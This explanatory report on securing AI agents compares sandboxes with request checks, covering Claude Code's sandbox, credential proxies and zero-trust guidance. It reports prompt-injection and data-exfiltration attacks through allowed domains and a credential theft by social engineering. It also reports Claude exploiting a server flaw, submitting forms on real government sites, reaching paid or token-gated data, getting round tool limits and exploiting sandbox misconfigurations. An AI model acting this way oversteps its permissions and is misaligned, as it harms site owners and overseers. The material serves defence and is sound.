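Somebody has to decide that the reconciler may email only the supplier on the invoice. An administrator can write careful rules but doesn't know what Ana will ask for tomorrow, and Ana, who does know, is unlikely to write a policy for every job. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that end users' rules usually become instructions that the model is asked to follow, while a program enforces developers' rules. Of the 14 policy layers it examined in commercial products, 11 used rules fixed before deployment, and none wrote or changed rules during a task.

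A model can write a policy for each job in seconds, but the company then has to trust that the model understands Ana's request correctly and that nobody has tampered with the model or the request. The model also reads the tool descriptions when it writes the policy, so they must be accurate, and Sapien's design assumes that they are. If an outside supplier can edit a description, an attacker may be able to influence the policy without touching Ana's request or any invoice.

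Models make mistakes when they write access rules, even without an attacker. In tests for *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026), when a model wrote policies directly, 60% of those that should have depended on ownership lacked the necessary condition. A rule meant to cover only Ana's invoices might therefore cover every accountant's, and the mistake is easy to miss because everything Ana tries still works. Rules that are too strict are easier to notice because users complain. For example, one of Sapien's policies required the name "London Luxury Hotel" from the user's request, but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury".

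*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) criticizes existing systems for usually leaving this translation to a model without validating the result. In *ActGov* (2026), a model only proposes policies, and a mathematical solver checks them against fixed security rules. The solver can prove that a policy never allows, say, a network connection prompted by untrusted text, but it can't determine whether the policy matches what Ana meant.

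When one agent hands work to another, the second agent should not get a new policy based on the first agent's message. *MasDrift* (2026) tests a design that writes the policy from the user's original request and passes it along with the work. Later agents can narrow the policy but never widen it, so an agent that lacks permission to send email can't gain it through another agent's message.

Li, Niu and colleagues also let a model derive AEGIS's profiles, but still want a person to review them where security matters most. Nobody could review a new policy for every invoice job, but an administrator could set outer limits once and let a model write a narrower policy within them. If the model left out a condition, the reconciler might still email the wrong supplier, but the outer limits would stop it from emailing an address outside the directory.

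## When does a sandbox contain an AI agent better than request checks?

A sandbox contains an AI agent better than request checks when the agent mostly runs programs and changes files. Request checks work better when the agent needs to use a service such as email and the harm depends on what it sends, though many jobs involve both kinds of work.

Suppose Leo, a developer at Ana's company, asks a coding agent to fix a bug in the program that imports invoices. The agent edits the source code, runs the tests, looks up the invoice that caused the error and emails the supplier for a corrected copy. It may read a file containing a stranger's instructions or choose a destructive way to finish the job. A sandbox limits the files, processes and network destinations that the agent's programs can reach, whatever the agent is trying to do.

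### What Claude Code's sandbox restricts

Leo uses Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. It runs on his laptop, and its sandbox surrounds the shell commands that the agent issues. Anthropic's documentation from October 2026 gives these defaults:

| | What a sandboxed command can do by default |
|---|---|
| Change files | Only in the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders Leo adds |
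| Read files | Almost anywhere on the laptop, including files that hold passwords and keys |
| Start processes | Yes, but they have the same limits |
| Connect to the network | Nowhere, until Leo or a setting allows a destination |
| Use credentials | Any it can read, unless Leo lists them for protection |

The operating system enforces these limits while a command runs. The command's only route to the internet is a proxy outside the sandbox, which checks each destination's name against a list.

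Claude Code also has permission rules, a form of request check. It evaluates them before a command starts, mainly from the command's text. Suppose a rule allows the agent to run the project's tests, and one test contains a line that deletes Leo's photos. The rule has no effect once the tests have started, but the operating system blocks the deletion because the photos are outside the project folder. The sandbox also blocks changes to Claude Code's settings files, since a command that could edit them could give itself more access.

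Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, and it doesn't run on Windows without a Linux layer. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it unless Leo or an administrator changes that setting. The agent can also retry a failed command outside the sandbox. Depending on the settings, the retry needs approval from Leo, approval from a second model, or no approval at all. A strict mode turns off these retries.

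The sandbox covers only shell commands. The agent's built-in file and web tools follow permission rules instead, and MCP servers on the laptop run with Leo's full access. To put everything behind one boundary, Leo has to run Claude Code itself in a container or a *virtual machine*, a simulated computer with its own operating system.

### Four tasks, two kinds of control

Leo's job includes four tasks that a sandbox and a request check handle differently. The table applies to a request check that blocks anything no rule allows.

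| Task | What the sandbox can observe | What a request check can observe | Which can judge the meaning | If a rule is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run generated code | Every file and connection the code opens | The command that starts it | Neither | The sandbox runs the code within its limits. The request check blocks all of it |
| Edit a local repository | Every change, including those made by scripts | Edits through the agent's file tool | Neither, though a reviewer can | The sandbox allows any edit inside the project. The request check blocks the edit |
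| Read a company database | A connection to the database | The query or the record | The request check | The sandbox blocks the connection. The request check blocks the query |
| Send email or pay | A connection to the service | The recipient, text or amount | The request check | The sandbox blocks the service. The request check blocks the message or payment |

The sandbox has its clearest advantage when an agent runs code it has generated. A command such as `python import_test.py` reveals almost nothing about the script, which may open thousands of files. A request check would have to predict what the script will do, while the sandbox only has to block a forbidden file access or connection when the script attempts it.

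When an agent can write to the repository, the sandbox protects the rest of the laptop but not the project. Anthropic warns that an agent can still modify the code in any folder it has permission to write to. If the agent adds a harmful line to the import program, the damage occurs when the company later runs that program outside the sandbox. The company has to rely on code review and provenance checks to catch the change.

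Most database drivers don't use Claude Code's sandbox proxy, so they can't connect from inside the sandbox even if Leo has allowed the database's address. He can exclude one script from the sandbox, but the script then runs with his full access, and the agent may be able to edit it first. It would be safer to give the agent a small service that looks up one invoice at a time and checks each request.

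Email has a similar problem. The proxy doesn't decrypt traffic by default, so it can't distinguish a message to the supplier from one to a competitor if both go through the same mail service.

### Fewer approvals, and limits on actions nobody foresaw

Claude Code originally asked for approval before it changed a file, ran a command or connected to the network. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved about 93% of these prompts. Anthropic also noticed that users became less attentive as the prompts multiplied. The approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness, since most of the requests were probably harmless.

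The sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, so a developer who used to get 100 now gets about 16. This is good evidence that a sandbox makes an agent less tiresome to use. The figure doesn't measure how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped, although a person with only 16 requests to read is more likely to notice a bad one.

A second model can also replace some approvals by reviewing commands. The one in Anthropic's automatic mode wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands, which would interrupt about 18% of harmless 50-command tasks if the errors are independent. It also misses about 17% of actions that go beyond what the user wanted, so Anthropic recommends it as an addition to a sandbox rather than a substitute.

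In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tested an attack that approval prompts were unlikely to stop. The researcher emailed a colleague and persuaded them to give Claude Code instructions that looked routine but included sending cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instructions came from the agent's own user, defences based on the user's intentions had nothing unusual to detect. Blocking the outside address or hiding the credential file would have prevented the theft without judging intent. With Claude Code's default settings, only the network limit would help, because sandboxed commands can still read credential files.

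A sandbox also doesn't require a list of everything an agent might try. *Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026) describes an agent that handles security incidents at Anthropic, where Clinton is deputy head of security. The agent could read production logs, post in the company's chat system and draft documents. In November 2025, the company gave it a newer model and changed nothing else. During an incident, the agent found the cause, noticed that no human had arrived, and asked another agent in the chat to write a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it went into production.

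Clinton concludes that companies should limit an agent's access without relying on what today's model seems able to do. The case supports him, although the limits were mostly permissions and a review step, not a sandbox. They also had a weakness, because the first agent couldn't change code itself but the chat system connected it to an agent that could.

### Harm through an allowed destination

A sandbox can't prevent harm that passes entirely through a connection the agent needs. Anthropic learned this from Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, which runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer. The sandbox allowed connections to Anthropic's own servers because the product couldn't work without them. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could get Claude to upload other files to an attacker's account on those same servers. The sandbox's proxy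 let the files through because their destination was on its list of allowed servers.

The Cowork case shows that an attacker can steal data even when an agent can reach only chosen domains, because many companies let customers, including attackers, open accounts on the same domain. Clinton's claim that such limits leave an attacker nowhere to send stolen data is therefore too strong. Anthropic now advises treating each allowed domain as a grant of everything an agent can do there. It fixed the sandbox by adding what is in effect a request check, a new proxy that reads each request to Anthropic's servers and accepts only those that carry the session's own token.

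Broad credentials create the same problem. If Leo's agent can reach the company's code hosting site with a token that covers every repository, the network rule doesn't protect the other repositories. Anthropic therefore advises companies deploying agents to make sure an agent can't use an allowed domain to leak data or trigger further requests. A narrower token would protect Leo's other repositories better than a stricter list of domains.

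Sandboxes also fail when people misconfigure them. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described a review of recent tests of unreleased models. The reviewers found no case of a model breaking through the boundary of the company's sandbox software to reach forbidden outside resources. They found configuration mistakes that models had exploited, though none led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox. This suggests that the software was more reliable than its configuration, but the company was reviewing its own work.

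An agent has the widest reach when it can use the live internet. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) groups what Claude did there and on other systems into four kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on its web-fetching tool. Some cases involved the websites of US federal, state and local government agencies.

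Anthropic notified the agencies and briefed the White House. It judged that the real-world impact was minimal and that the behaviour was much less severe than in incidents it had reported in July and September. It left out many details to protect the organizations involved, so outsiders can't easily check that judgement.

Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic has cut live web access for its internal evaluations. An evaluation tests what a model will do, including things it shouldn't, so the testers have to expect mistakes. If the model wrongly submits a form on a real website, an official may have to deal with it, but using a copy of the site keeps the form inside the test.

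A list of allowed domains can't permit reading a page while blocking a form submission, because both go to the same site. A request check could refuse the form, but only if somebody had written a rule for it. The websites' own restrictions sometimes failed too, including those that put data behind a token or fee. Cutting off the live web doesn't require anyone to anticipate such actions, but the evaluations then provide less evidence of how the model behaves on real websites.

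Strong isolation also hides the agent from the company's security staff. Their monitoring software can detect that Cowork's virtual machine is running but can't inspect the programs inside it. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that these don't equal live monitoring. Under NIST's tenets, an organization should monitor all its devices, so a company that adopts a sealed sandbox needs another source of that information.

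### Combining the two

SP 800-207 lists application sandboxing among the ways to deploy zero trust. In that design, approved programs run in containers or virtual machines on an employee's device and request access through an enforcement point, which refuses requests from the device's other programs. Rose and colleagues mainly wanted to protect a trusted program from an infected laptop, whereas Leo wants to protect his laptop from the program. In both cases, the sandbox separates the program from everything else, and the enforcement point decides which resources the program can use.

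Sandboxing and request checks work well together for an AI agent when credentials stay outside the sandbox and a proxy is the only way out. Suppose the agent asks the proxy to look up an invoice. The proxy identifies the agent, checks the request against a policy, adds the real credential and forwards the request. A misled agent can't leak the credential because it never has it. It can still request any invoice that the policy allows, so the policy has to be narrow.

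Claude Code can do part of this. Leo can *mask* a token, so that sandboxed commands get a placeholder and the proxy inserts the real token only in requests to destinations he has chosen. The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to do this, which requires an experimental setting. Masking protects the token but doesn't add any check on the request's contents.

In Cowork's remote sessions, according to Clinton, all traffic leaving the sandbox passes through a proxy that the sandbox can't reconfigure, and another proxy adds the credentials for calls to connected services. Administrators can also remove individual actions from a service. For example, an agent that reads web pages could draft emails but not send them. Removing actions limits Leo's email task better than a list of domains or a rule that allows the whole mail service.

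Benkovich and Valkov (2026), in *Agyn*, describe an open-source platform that builds a similar combination into Kubernetes. If Leo's agent ran on it, the invoice lookup would work roughly like this:

1. Leo sends the agent a message. Agyn starts a *pod*, a group of containers, for his conversation and gives it its own certificate.
2. The agent runs in one container. The MCP server that connects to the invoice database runs in another, which holds the database password. The two have separate files and processes and share only a local network connection.
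3. The agent asks the MCP server for the invoice. The MCP server uses the password and returns the result.
4. When the agent calls one of the platform's services, an encrypted network verifies its certificate before the service's code handles anything. The agent can reach only services that a policy lists.
5. A gateway passes the agent's identity along, so the services behind it can tell which agent made the call.
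6. After five idle minutes, Agyn stops the pod and deletes its network identity.

Agyn keeps the agent's workspace for the next message, which is convenient for Leo but could also preserve a malicious note that the agent saved there. Anthropic expects this problem to grow as agents keep more information between sessions.

Benkovich and Valkov want a system to authorize each request to an internal service, but the network policies they describe mostly control which services an agent can reach. A finer permission system, modelled on Google's Zanzibar, controls who may configure an agent or take part in its conversations. So the MCP server or the database behind it still determines whether the agent may read a particular invoice. Spending caps and narrower network policies are unfinished.

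The paper's two authors conclude that even a compromised model can't leak credentials or reach unauthorized services. The claim about leaks is plausible for credentials that never enter the agent's container, but they report no attacks or other security tests. Their evaluation is a feature table that compares Agyn with four other platforms and gives only Agyn a tick in every column. A dash can mean partial support or that the authors didn't know. Both authors work for the company that develops Agyn, so the paper is better evidence that Agyn's parts fit together than that it is safer than its competitors.

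A proxy that holds all the credentials is an attractive target for attackers. Anthropic found that established tools such as virtual machines and operating system filters held up across its products, while the proxy it wrote itself failed. A company that combines a sandbox with request checks should probably spend most of its testing on its proxy.

### Anthropic's guide and its critics

Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (27 May 2026) announces a guide that also combines the two approaches. The guide groups controls into three tiers, Foundation, Advanced and Optimized, so that a company can choose based on its experience and risk tolerance. Its eight-phase plan covers identity, access, sandboxing, checks on the agent's inputs and outputs, and protection of its memory.

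Vendors use different names for the tiers. Sprinto, which sells compliance software, calls the first two Foundation and Enterprise, and describes Foundation as the baseline that every organization with agents should meet now. Pomerium's *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* (2026) adds that this baseline is supposed to rise over time.

The guide's most useful idea is to test whether each control makes an attack impossible or only tedious. Sprinto explains that an attacker with AI can make 10,000 attempts for little more than the cost of 10. Anthropic reports that, in one benchmark, prompt injection against its Claude Opus 4.7 model succeeded in about 0.1% of single attempts, but in 5–6% of cases after 100 attempts that adapted to the defence. By the guide's test, a missing network route is a strong control for the destinations it covers, while an approval request to Leo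 is a weak one.

*Zero Trust, Zero Citations*, a newsletter article, supports the test but objects that attackers also have to pay for their AI models. Its main criticism is that the guide names no authors or sources. According to the article, the guide goes from a 1994 doctoral thesis straight to NIST's 2020 publication in its history of zero trust, leaving out the Jericho Forum and Kindervag. The article also says that the guide merges the separate civilian and military deadlines into a single 2027 requirement for all federal agencies, and that much of its product advice just lists features.

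These are real faults in a document that security managers are meant to trust, though the article calls the document's threat descriptions and tiered controls competent. The article overstates one criticism by claiming that perimeter defence stopped being companies' main strategy more than 15 years ago, which doesn't fit what Ward and Beyer observed in 2014.

Most of the companies promoting the guide sell related products. Anthropic sells Claude Code and Cowork, and its announcement ends with an advertisement for Claude Security. The podcast Practical AI (2026) also points out this commercial interest. AppGate's *Impossible, Not Tedious* presents its network access product as a way to meet Anthropic's standard. Varonis' *Zero Trust for AI Agents* calls the framework sound and then discusses enforcing it, which is the data security company's business.

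*Anthropic's Zero Trust Agents*, an article in a newsletter that promotes a book by Eric Broda and Davis Broda, objects that even when an agent has a verified identity, a good sandbox and a short list of approved tools, the company still has to decide whether a particular action belongs to the current task. The article proposes a short-lived grant for each operation, such as permission to run the tests in one repository for the next five minutes. A separate program would verify the grant and perform the operation, and the agent would be unable to perform it directly.

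The objection is partly unfair, since Anthropic's announcement also calls for permissions that apply to one task. But the objection is right about what a sandbox leaves undecided. The proposed grant could limit Leo's agent to one email to the supplier on the faulty invoice, though the article reports no tests of how often its system would write that condition correctly.
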